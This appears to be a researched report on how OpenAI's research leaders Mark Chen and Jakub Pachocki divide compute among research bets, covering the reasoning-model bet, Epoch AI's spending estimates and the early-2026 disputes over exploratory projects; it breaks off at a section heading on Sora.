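# Mark Chen on how OpenAI allocates compute and chooses research bets

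## Chen's role and the bet on reasoning models, to September 2025

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, decide which research projects get compute. Compute is processing capacity, mostly on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI has less of it than its researchers want, and a GPU that is training the next commercial model can't also test an idea that may fail. How Chen and Pachocki divide compute is therefore a fair guide to OpenAI's priorities, and probably a better one than its mission statements.

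Chen described the compute shortage to a gathering of investors in *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025). He said he could use three times the compute immediately, and that ten times as much might take him two weeks. Someone in the audience had just asked how companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars could justify data centers costing hundreds of billions, so he had reason to stress demand. On *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm, the host Rene Haas asked what besides GPUs was holding the industry back, and Chen answered that it needed more researchers and more ideas. The two answers are compatible, since testing one promising idea at larger scale can take an enormous amount of compute. Even with more GPUs, researchers would still have to choose which ideas to test.

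Pre-training is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns by predicting large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and OpenAI uses it to teach models to reason. Post-training is later work that shapes how a pre-trained model behaves. Chen told the podcast Latent Space in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that his research organization is divided roughly along these lines, with one group for pre-training, one for reinforcement learning, and one for post-training and alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Each group scales up its existing method and looks for new ones. In this report, "exploratory research" means the search for new methods, as distinct from training a model for release, and a "bet" is a research direction that gets large resources before anyone knows whether it works.

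Chen joined OpenAI in 2018 as a resident, a position for people without a doctorate in the field. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then leading its research, trained him in machine learning. Chen was head of frontiers research, which included work on reasoning, before he became chief research officer in March 2025. His account of the bet on reasoning models is therefore about his own area. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that Chen would "tightly integrate research and product development" and move research into products faster.

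Chen told Latent Space that he and Pachocki manage the research jointly in many ways. Both steer the company's evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. When they notice a capability that the models lack, they push for a test of it, which gives researchers a target. Chen described dividing compute among projects as one part of his job and a chance to ask whether the most important areas are really getting the machines and people. By December 2025, when he recorded *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he had about 300 projects to rank.

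Chen and Pachocki differ a little in their published views on where progress comes from. Chen told Haas that better algorithms had contributed slightly more than additional compute. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the path of scaling, and observes that meaningful ones tend to come to those with access to compute. Either view makes a strong case for giving GPUs to exploratory research, but Pachocki's implies that each project needs a lot of compute, because researchers have to work at the scale where discoveries happen.

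### The bet on reasoning

When Latent Space's host asked for an idea that people had expected to fail, Chen named reasoning as one of the biggest examples. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Earlier GPT models answered immediately.

OpenAI had wanted something like this for years. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Pachocki and Chen told the venture capital firm a16z that the company worked on reinforcement learning before it had language models, and struggled for a long time to decide what the learning system should practice on. One idea was a simulated island where artificial agents would learn to collaborate and compete. Language models offered a better answer, because a model that had already learned from a great deal of human writing could practice on problems stated in words. Researchers then began combining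 reinforcement learning with language models.

Pachocki dates the breakthrough to mid-2023, when a project named RLSlow produced the first results that made its researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He writes that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes, and about how to alert anyone to it. The essay appeared three years later and gives no figures for the results, so it is better evidence of what the project's leaders believed in 2023 than of how strong the results were.

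To train a reasoning model, researchers give a pre-trained model problems whose answers they can check, such as math problems or coding tasks. The model writes a chain of thought and then an answer. A correct answer earns a reward, and the training makes the kind of reasoning that led to it more likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up useful habits. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports, for example, that o1, the first reasoning model the company released, learned to break complex problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

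The method depends on being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen conceded to Latent Space that it works least well in areas such as creative writing, where two experts can read the same work and disagree wildly. He told Haas that fields such as drug discovery will never have as much data as the whole internet, and that reasoning offers a way to use compute productively to learn from a smaller amount. Pre-training improves a model by using more data and more compute. Where the reasoning method applied, it gave OpenAI a second way to use compute when data ran short, which was a considerable attraction for a company whose main plan was to use ever larger computers.

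People inside OpenAI objected to the reasoning bet mainly because pre-training followed by post-training was already giving good results and looked likely to give more, not because they doubted that reasoning could work. In Chen's telling, they naturally asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" Any GPU used for an unproven method was unavailable for one with known returns, and Chen does not think the doubters were wrong about those returns. He told Latent Space that the scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance, have held over almost ten orders of magnitude, and he rejects the claim that pre-training is dead. The dispute was over whether to put the next unit of compute where the gains were predictable or use some of it to find out whether a second source of improvement existed.

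Chen credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others who believed in reasoning early. Even with their backing, he said, it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind reasoning as a fundamental bet. By his account, OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research before, so when one of them gets excited about a direction, others give that a lot of weight. Researchers can also change managers' minds with results, and Chen said that several core parts of the roadmap began that way. The reasoning bet seems to have had both senior supporters and the RLSlow results. An equally good idea from someone without a reputation or the compute to produce a striking result would have had a harder time, though Chen did not draw that conclusion himself.

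It is also hard to know when a bet has failed. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Pachocki and Chen said that getting the first reasoning models to work, like getting larger pre-trained models to work, had required getting past repeated bugs. Some were software errors, which can sit in the code for months and invalidate every experiment without anyone knowing. Others were mistaken assumptions about the problem. A run of bad results may therefore mean that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug, and the people allocating compute can't easily tell which. If they stop projects at the first disappointing results, they will lose some good ones, but they will never stop any project if they always wait for one more bug fix.

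OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, a little over a year after the RLSlow results. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast with three of its researchers, introduced it as the most general combination so far of language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It led on a number of mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, but was better at mathematics than at essays. In August 2025 GPT-5 combined the two lines in one product, which answers quickly or reasons at length depending on the question. In an interview with the YouTube host Matthew Berman, *Mark Chen* (2025), Chen credited the post-training team under Max Schwarzer with making the reasoning models fast and reliable enough to be part of that product.

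This story is persuasive as an account of one decision, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's judgment in general, because Chen picked the example after it had succeeded. Judging how well he and Pachocki choose would require knowing which other directions senior researchers believed in just as strongly in 2023, how much compute each received, and what came of it. The story does show that the company was willing to put compute into a second method while the first was still improving, but neither man has said how much compute reasoning received before it worked.

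### Product research and exploratory research

Altman had asked Chen to bring research and products closer together. By the summer of 2025, Chen was also saying that some researchers were kept separate from the product schedule.

Chen gave two interviews on August 7, the day GPT-5 came out. When Berman asked about the tension between research and product at OpenAI, Chen replied that "the research really is the product." He said that breakthroughs become things people find useful, and the product in turn allows OpenAI to do more research. He called the balance delicate. He also said that the ideas combined in a model like GPT-5 come from exploratory teams for architecture (the design of the neural network), optimization (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) and other areas. Early in a project, these teams produce a scattershot set of ideas. Over time they narrow the set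 to the ideas that are working, which then go into the model together.

The other interview was with the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), a machine-written summary, Chen described a product research group that controls the release schedule and draws on the wider research organization, while exploratory researchers work without pressure to ship. In the summary, he calls the exploratory side a "lazier pipeline", where ideas have time to mature. A machine-written summary is poor evidence of his exact words, but the arrangement fits what Chen told Berman the same day.

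The separation also fits Altman's instruction better than it first appears to, because product researchers can quickly turn an exploratory team's finished idea into a release, even if that team had no release date in mind. But it may not protect exploratory research much. It keeps deadlines away from the exploratory researchers, but both groups run their experiments on the same company's GPUs, and an exploratory team can do little if its compute goes to a launch. Berman asked how Chen weighed compute for pre-training against compute for reinforcement learning. Chen said that OpenAI was investing heavily in both, but gave no proportions. He said that reinforcement learning felt as early as language models had in the days of GPT-2, with much still to explore, and that pre-training had fresh energy from synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training other models.

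Chen was also proud that the research roadmap had hardly changed in several years, even after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models. He told Berman that OpenAI was "not a very reactionary company" in its research. This seems to conflict a little with the history of o1, which falls within those years and, by his own account, took a lot of steering. The most likely explanation is that the roadmap is very broad. When Latent Space later asked how general the high-level plan was, he named three areas: pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. He said that the order of work and the relative resources could change within that plan. If so, OpenAI could move most of its GPUs from one area to another without changing the roadmap.

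### The automated researcher

By September 2025, Pachocki and Chen had told a16z that the big target of their research was an automated researcher, an AI system that discovers new ideas by itself. The obvious first use for such a system is machine learning research, OpenAI's own field. They thought that could become "a little bit self-referential", so they also wanted to see it make progress in other sciences.

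They proposed to measure progress by how long a model can keep reasoning usefully on one problem. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, they put that time at roughly one to five hours, when models were close to mastering high-school competitions in subjects such as mathematics. Extending that time would take better memory and better planning over long stretches. They expected the old tests to matter less because many were nearly saturated. Reinforcement learning had also made scores harder to interpret, since researchers could now train a model to be expert in one domain without making it much better at anything else. The next tests would measure actual discoveries and results with economic value.

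Pachocki soon predicted that OpenAI would have systems able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Despite much argument about the company's direction, Chen was still describing a long-term roadmap "towards an automated researcher" in February 2026, in a statement in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

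This goal affects which other bets look worthwhile. If models will soon produce many of the new ideas, a project that would take people five years is less attractive, because a machine might do it sooner. Chen expressed a view close to this when he told Latent Space in June 2026 that there were still new bets to make, but probably not many, and that the window for them was small. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular if it concentrated on that, but the company has chosen not to because he considers automating alignment research and building AI that improves AI more urgent.

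## The December 2025 account: ranking 300 projects and paying for exploration

Chen's fullest account of how OpenAI divides its compute comes from an interview with the technology journalist Ashlee Vance on his podcast, Core Memory. The episode, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, came out on December 1, 2025. According to Core Memory's episode notes, *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025), they recorded it a couple of days after Google released Gemini 3. Chen was therefore defending a long-term research plan in the same week that Google's new model made OpenAI look as if it might be falling behind.

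### The review

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review all of OpenAI's research projects. They list them in a spreadsheet, which had about 300 entries at the time, try to understand each one as deeply as they can, and then rank them. Chen said it was very important to keep the "core roadmap" in focus while doing this, meaning the small set of research directions that the company's research leaders put first. A good idea that adds little to those directions will presumably rank below a duller one that adds a lot. Finally, they tell researchers what the priorities are, both in words and through the compute that each project gets.

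Chen did not explain how a project's rank determines how many GPUs it gets, and he gave no figures for how OpenAI divides its compute. Two companies could rank the same 300 projects in the same order, yet one could give nearly all its compute to the top five while the other spread it down the list. The division of compute would therefore reveal more about OpenAI's priorities than the ranking does.

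Vance compared the process to the page-one meeting at The New York Times, where every editor has spent weeks on a story and believes it belongs on the front page. Chen agreed that it was difficult and said the hardest decisions are those where he has to tell people that "this is a project that we just can't fund right now." He considers that good leadership, because researchers need to know which results would move the program forward, and everything else has to be "clearly number two." Chen also said that people are very creative in the "backroom deals" they try to make for GPUs. He told this as a joke about his job and did not say whether the deals work. If some do, well-connected researchers have an advantage outside the formal ranking.

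Chen put the number of people at 500, which Vance took to be the research team within a company of thousands. That is an average of about 1.7 people for each of the 300 projects, but a few of the projects are the giant frontier models, which need large teams. If the ten biggest projects took 250 people, for example, the other 290 would have fewer than one person each. Many projects in the spreadsheet must therefore have only one researcher, or someone who is also working on something else. The average is even less useful for estimating compute, because one person can run an experiment on a handful of GPUs or on thousands.

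If Chen and Pachocki discussed each of the 300 projects for only ten minutes, a single review would take 50 hours. They probably spend much longer on the big projects and rely on research managers for the rest, so a small project's rank may depend heavily on how well its manager understands and argues for it.

Reviewing projects this often could be hard on slow ones. Chen helps coach the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, and he told Vance that managing contestants is a lot like managing researchers. Researchers have good and bad months, and strings of failures are part of the work. Some of his best people produce a huge number of ideas, many of them not good, and then come up with a phenomenal one just as he is starting to wonder whether they are worth it. A project run by someone like that could go through several reviews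 with nothing to show. Chen didn't say how many bad reviews a project can survive.

### Exploration and the finished model

When Vance asked how anyone could decide which projects merit GPUs, Chen said that OpenAI looks for the next paradigm and is willing to commit resources to the search, rather than replicating other labs' results or catching up with them on benchmarks. He said that most people might be surprised that OpenAI puts more compute into exploration than into "training the actual artifact". By the artifact he meant the finished model that a main training run produces.

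This is the most specific thing Chen told Vance about where the compute goes, but it is still quite vague. He gave no figures or time period, and he did not define exploration. Suppose a team tries a new method on a tiny model, checks that it still works on a medium-sized one, and then uses it in the main run. The first test is exploration and the main run is training the artifact, but the second test could count as either. Engineering work is also hard to classify. Chen refuses to put research scientists above engineers because training a big model depends on many small gains, such as slightly faster kernels (the programs that carry out calculations on a GPU). Those gains can help an experiment and a commercial model equally. His comparison also left out inference, the compute OpenAI uses to answer its customers, so exploration could use more compute than training the artifact and still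 take a modest share of the total.

The best outside check is an estimate for 2024 from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI started with press reports based on documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The reports put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put actual research spending at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development.

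It then estimated what OpenAI had spent on final training runs, which directly produced the models the company released or announced from roughly the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, a large model in that group, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $346 million. For the other models, it estimated how many calculations the training required and converted that to a cost. It assumed that the final training of the early reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the models they were built on.

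Together, these runs cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the $5 billion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the rest as a mixture of scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other development work. The estimate has wide error bars, and the investor documents, dated September 2024, relied on projections for the last three months of the year. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong for final runs to have taken most of the money.

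Chen's claim is therefore very plausible, but weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, the claim is true as long as it spent slightly more than that on exploration, which would be little more than a tenth of its spending on research and development compute. The company could still have spent most of the rest on preparing known methods for the next release.

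There is also some evidence against Chen's suggestion that heavy spending on exploration sets OpenAI apart. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese AI companies, disclosed their research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final training runs and compared the shares:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
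|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected a company that follows the leaders to need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai divides its compute much as OpenAI does. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. But if Z.ai uses nearly nine tenths of its research and development compute for something other than final runs, a similar figure at OpenAI doesn't by itself show that OpenAI is unusually devoted to finding new paradigms. Developing any large model seems to take a lot of compute beyond the final run.

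The estimates also measure spending rather than calculations. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug, than during a final run. The final runs' share of calculations is therefore probably larger than their share of spending.

All of this was a year old by the time Chen spoke to Vance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion, while the final training run for its new flagship model had shrunk. The final model's share of compute may well have fallen that year, which would support Chen's claim. But Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably kept OpenAI from taking the extra time and compute that a larger run would have needed. A small final run can therefore result from a rush to release a model as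 well as from a decision to favor exploration. Epoch AI also expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI still refers readers to its 2024 estimate for how OpenAI divides compute between experiments and final runs. OpenAI's 2024 compute budget was about a seventh of its 2026 budget, so the company may divide its compute quite differently now.

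### The case against chasing rivals

Vance asked how OpenAI could keep to its own plan when competitors were overtaking it on benchmarks. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen replied that a lab can always ship an incremental update that puts it ahead for a couple of weeks or months, but this is not a sustainable way to do research. He said that finding the next paradigm matters much more, because the lab that finds it can shape its development and will understand the side directions around it. He gave the bet on reasoning as an example.

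It is a good example, but it also shows the limits of the advantage. By December 2025 DeepSeek had released reasoning models that equaled GPT-5.1, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws*. OpenAI's lead lasted far longer than a couple of weeks, but rivals closed it within fifteen months of the o1 preview. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost of a model is finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. The more easily competitors can do this, the less a lab gains by paying to make the discovery first.

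Vance also said that spending on research at large companies tends to dwindle as managers concentrate on products. Chen said that OpenAI is still a pure AI research company at its core. He called concentrating on research "the best head fake" for creating value, arguing that a company that wins at research will find the commercial part very easy. He thinks worrying too much about the bottom line is a trap.

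Commercial success had followed OpenAI's research. Epoch AI put the company's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, and Analytics India Magazine reported that annual revenue was heading for $20 billion by the end of 2025. But the 2024 revenue was less than OpenAI spent on research and development compute alone, and HSBC warned that the company might still be unprofitable in 2030. Good research may make revenue easy to find without bringing in enough to pay for itself. Chen can treat the bottom line as something that will take care of itself as long as investors cover the difference, and his argument has not yet been tested without their money.

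### The return to pre-training

A few minutes after explaining why OpenAI doesn't react to competitors, Chen told Vance that he and Pachocki had spent the last half year "supercharging" the company's pre-training. They had built what he called a superstar team and made sure it covered all the important areas. As a result, he said, OpenAI had models, not yet released, that could easily compete with Gemini 3 on pre-training.

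Later in the conversation, he explained why the effort was necessary. OpenAI had put so much into reasoning over two years that it "lost a little bit of muscle" in pre-training and post-training, according to Analytics India Magazine. The colleagues who had objected to the reasoning bet had a point about this drawback. Chen added that OpenAI still saw a lot of room in pre-training and had already begun training much stronger models.

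Other reports support the admission. The Information attributed Gemini 3's strength to better pre-training, where it said OpenAI had recently struggled. It added that many researchers think pre-training is the key to models that can handle subjects outside their training data. If they are right, the weakness is serious for a company trying to build an automated researcher. Analytics India Magazine also cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a next-generation model since GPT-4o, in May 2024. That claim seems too strong, since GPT-4.5 came later and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run was very large. It is more plausible if limited to OpenAI's main products, since SemiAnalysis believes GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o.

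The pre-training effort dates from about May 2025, six months before the interview, so it can't have been a response to the release of Gemini 3 in November. But OpenAI's leaders did have Google in mind before the release. According to *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* (Sun, 2025), Altman told staff in October that Shallotpeat, a model in development, would challenge Gemini 3. eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* describes Shallotpeat as an attempt to fix problems in pre-training. A second model, Garlic, used some of the same fixes. According to The Information, Chen told colleagues in late November, around the time of the interview, that Garlic was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on coding and reasoning, and that OpenAI wanted to release a version as soon as possible.

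Comparing a new model with its rivals is normal, and Chen told Vance that benchmarks "only tell you so much". He tests new models with his own puzzle about building a random number generator, which none of them had quite solved. But rebuilding a strength that OpenAI had let weaken, in the area where its main competitor was doing best, is hard to distinguish from catching up. His principle seems to hold better for big new bets, such as reasoning, than for the methods that every leading lab needs. OpenAI can't risk falling far behind on those methods, whatever it thinks of benchmarks.

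Altman was making much the same case to employees as Chen made to Vance. In a memo that eWeek describes, he asked them to stay focused on "very ambitious bets" even if that left OpenAI "temporarily behind in the current regime". Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT on the day Vance's episode came out.

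## The dispute over long-term research and small projects, early 2026

Altman sent his code red memo on December 1, 2025. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted ChatGPT to make better images, adapt more to each user, and respond faster and more reliably, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents that carry out health and shopping tasks for users.

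The delayed projects were products, and OpenAI was counting on several of them for revenue. Fortune (2025) described the delay as temporary and noted that the work had been expected to bring OpenAI closer to breaking even by 2030. The code red therefore hurt the business plan first, and by itself is weak evidence that Altman took compute away from exploratory research. But a surge requires people and GPUs, and two months later current and former employees described research projects that couldn't get enough of either.

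### Applying for compute

The Financial Times reported on February 3, 2026, that ten people said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also carried the article. As part of this shift, OpenAI had closed projects unrelated to language models over the previous year, so the code red can't explain all of the changes.

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, as researchers do at other large technology companies. Multiple people close to OpenAI said that in recent months researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused credits, and that others got too few to find out whether their idea worked.

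A grant that is too small can do more harm than a refusal. Suppose a researcher designs a new kind of neural network that beats the standard one only in large models. If the researcher gets only enough credits to test small models, the new design will do slightly worse. That result is accurate but is weak evidence about the idea, and it may still count against the project at the next review.

The teams behind Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, felt neglected and short of resources. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI considered these projects less relevant to ChatGPT.

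The accounts come from anonymous sources, and people who were denied resources have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The sources gave no figures for how many requests OpenAI refused, or for how often it refused language-model researchers. Any company short of GPUs will have many employees who can truthfully report a refusal.

Still, their account fits what Chen told Vance in December about lower-priority projects and bargaining for GPUs. A former senior employee, quoted in The Irish Times, recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen to the main bets", and a person familiar with OpenAI's research said that life outside the central teams was becoming "increasingly political". The two sides seem to be describing the same policy and disagreeing about its drawbacks. Even some of the former employees sympathized with it, and one called the competition a "crazy, cut-throat race"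 that often requires a company to do what it knows best.

### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

The best-documented refusal involved Jerry Tworek, one of OpenAI's most successful researchers. He joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reports that he ran the reasoning models team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and its successor o3. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* records that he announced his departure on January 5, 2026, and gave as his reason an interest in research that is "hard to do at OpenAI".

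The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change in strategy, but unlike Tworek's complaint about resources, they offer little evidence about compute. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, left for Anthropic after she was given the job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, a mission two people called "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

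He wanted to work on continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Today's models mostly learn during training, which adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights. These stay fixed while people use the model. If a user explains a company's filing rules, the model can follow them for the rest of the conversation, but because its weights don't change, someone has to supply the rules again next time. A model with continual learning would retain the rules permanently, as a new employee would.

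People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. According to people who knew about the disagreement, Pachocki wasn't convinced by the particular method Tworek had chosen and saw more promise in the language-model architecture that OpenAI already had. If so, the refusal was at least partly a scientific judgment, which makes it a poor example of a company giving up research for a chatbot.

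Respected supporters had helped the reasoning bet, but Tworek had a strong record and still couldn't get the resources he wanted. Pachocki helps decide both which science is promising and who gets the GPUs, so a researcher who fails to persuade him has few other people at OpenAI to turn to.

Pachocki gave his own view of continual learning in April on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint, in the episode *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). When the host mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to work on the subject, Pachocki said he found the movement a little confusing, because he regards continual learning as exactly what OpenAI is building. He traced the idea to GPT-3, whose appeal was that it could learn from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. In his view, OpenAI scales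 up pre-training and reinforcement learning largely to improve this ability.

Pachocki and Tworek could therefore both be telling the truth, because OpenAI was working on continual learning but wouldn't support the version Tworek believed in. Pachocki's best argument is his claim that scaling the current methods had produced the most progress on the problem so far. But that progress partly reflects where the compute went, since a method that has never been given much compute can't have produced comparable results.

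Tworek made a broader case on the Core Memory podcast, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes. He said that all the major labs were optimizing the same technology, the transformer, a neural network design that the industry had been scaling up for six years. He blamed competition, which forces companies to keep showing strength, and very high pay, which makes researchers afraid to risk their jobs. He also blamed organization charts, because fixed team responsibilities make it hard to do research that spans teams. Continual learning may be an example, since it would blur the line between training a model and using it, and so does not fit neatly into a research organization divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning and post-training.

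Tworek disagreed with OpenAI about what it should focus on, but he didn't object to focus itself. He praised Anthropic for its focus and for what it had achieved in coding with less compute and a smaller team. He had also changed his mind about his own specialty, reinforcement learning. He once expected that scaling it up would lead directly to AGI (AI with general abilities at a human level), but now thought AGI would also require continual learning and better perception.

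### What counts as long-term research

When Tworek left, Chen said that OpenAI was "very excited about our 2026 roadmap" and its progress toward an automated scientist, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). In a fuller statement to the Financial Times, which The Irish Times printed, he said that long-term, foundational research remained central to OpenAI and accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". He added that hundreds of bottom-up projects, which researchers start themselves, were exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product. He argued that putting research into use improves the science by speeding up feedback and adding rigor.

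This is a stronger claim than the one he made to Vance, that exploration got more compute than training the finished model. "Our compute" could mean all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to answer ChatGPT's users. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, half of what OpenAI spent on research and inference together was about $3.4 billion. To reach that amount, long-term research would have needed about three quarters of the research and development compute outside the final training runs, leaving a quarter for routine work on the next release. If Chen meant a majority of research and development compute alone, a little over half of the compute outside the final runs would have been enough.

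Chen gave no figures for 2026, and he didn't answer the most specific complaint, that researchers who didn't work on language models were being refused compute or granted too little to be useful. The fact that there were hundreds of projects doesn't show how much compute they shared.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI has 100 units of research compute and uses 45 for the final training of models and 55 for exploration. If 50 of those 55 go to language models, only five are left for all other exploration, including video, robotics and new kinds of networks.

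Chen can correctly say that exploration gets more compute than final training and, if he counts all exploration as long-term, that long-term research gets the majority. But if 200 projects outside language models share five units equally, each gets 0.025 of a unit. A researcher who needs a quarter of a unit to test an idea properly would need the shares of ten projects.

The next question is how much of the language-model work is really long-term. Suppose 30 of its 50 units go to experiments that prepare known methods for the next release, and 20 go to finding new ones:

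| Hypothetical use of research compute | Units | Long-term, if all exploration counts | Long-term, if only new methods count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Language models, preparing known methods | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Language models, new methods | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 25 |

With the same allocation, long-term research gets 55 percent of the compute by one definition and 25 percent by the other. Because these numbers are invented, they can't show which description fits OpenAI better. To settle that, Chen would have to publish how OpenAI divides its exploration compute and which definition of long-term research he used.

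In his April interview, Pachocki said that he and his colleagues explicitly budget a large chunk of compute for the most scalable methods, the ones they believe do most to drive general model intelligence. In The Transcript Desk's version of the interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he conceded that this isn't always the most efficient use of the machines, because the same compute could slightly speed up many smaller projects. He thinks that without such a rule they could easily spread the compute too thinly and neglect what matters most.

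The rule protects one kind of long-term research by reserving compute for large, general methods, so that small projects don't use it up. Ernest Chiang's blog post *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, which includes a rough transcript of the interview, describes the reserve as compute for the "core product line". But Pachocki was talking about research methods, and he said that research had increasingly decoupled from OpenAI's short-term product strategies.

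A new idea will still have trouble qualifying for that reserve. Pachocki said he asks whether OpenAI understands a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it. A researcher with a strange new approach usually can't answer the first two questions without first running larger experiments. The questions are sensible before committing thousands of GPUs, but they favor extensions of what already works.

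Pachocki also gave a reason why near-term work might now deserve more compute, even at a company devoted to research. He said research leaders normally try not to worry too much about the immediate quality of their models, but models are starting to do much of the research themselves, so their quality will soon greatly affect how fast it goes. Improving the current model would then help every later project. The argument is plausible, but it stretches the meaning of "long-term research" further, since almost any improvement to a language model could qualify.

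### The complaint from the product side

Some employees had nearly the opposite complaint from Tworek's. The Information reported in *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* that employees had seen usage surge after every big upgrade in earlier years. ChatGPT later kept gaining users, but several employees said that smarter models and their new ability to do in-depth research or calculations didn't seem to matter to most users.

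Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product side, described an arrangement that could produce this result. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans quotes her as saying that "Jakub and Mark set the research direction for the long run." She says that after months of work, a researcher messages her about something "pretty cool" and asks how she will use it in ChatGPT or products for businesses. Evans puts her remark next to Steve Jobs's advice to start with the customer's experience and work backward to the technology.

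These accounts cast doubt on the idea that ChatGPT simply took over OpenAI's research. OpenAI's leaders seem to have concentrated compute on language models that could reason about hard problems, which left little compute for Tworek's approach or for video. People who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe, might never notice the resulting gains. Most users would be more likely to notice improvements in Altman's code red priorities, such as speed and personalization.

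Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's advantage had moved from research to the habits of its hundreds of millions of users. If she is right, Chen's belief that winning at research will make the commercial part easy is becoming less reliable. In that case, OpenAI has a good business reason to move compute toward ordinary use, though users' habits won't help it build an automated researcher.

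### Sora and the shortage in spring 2026

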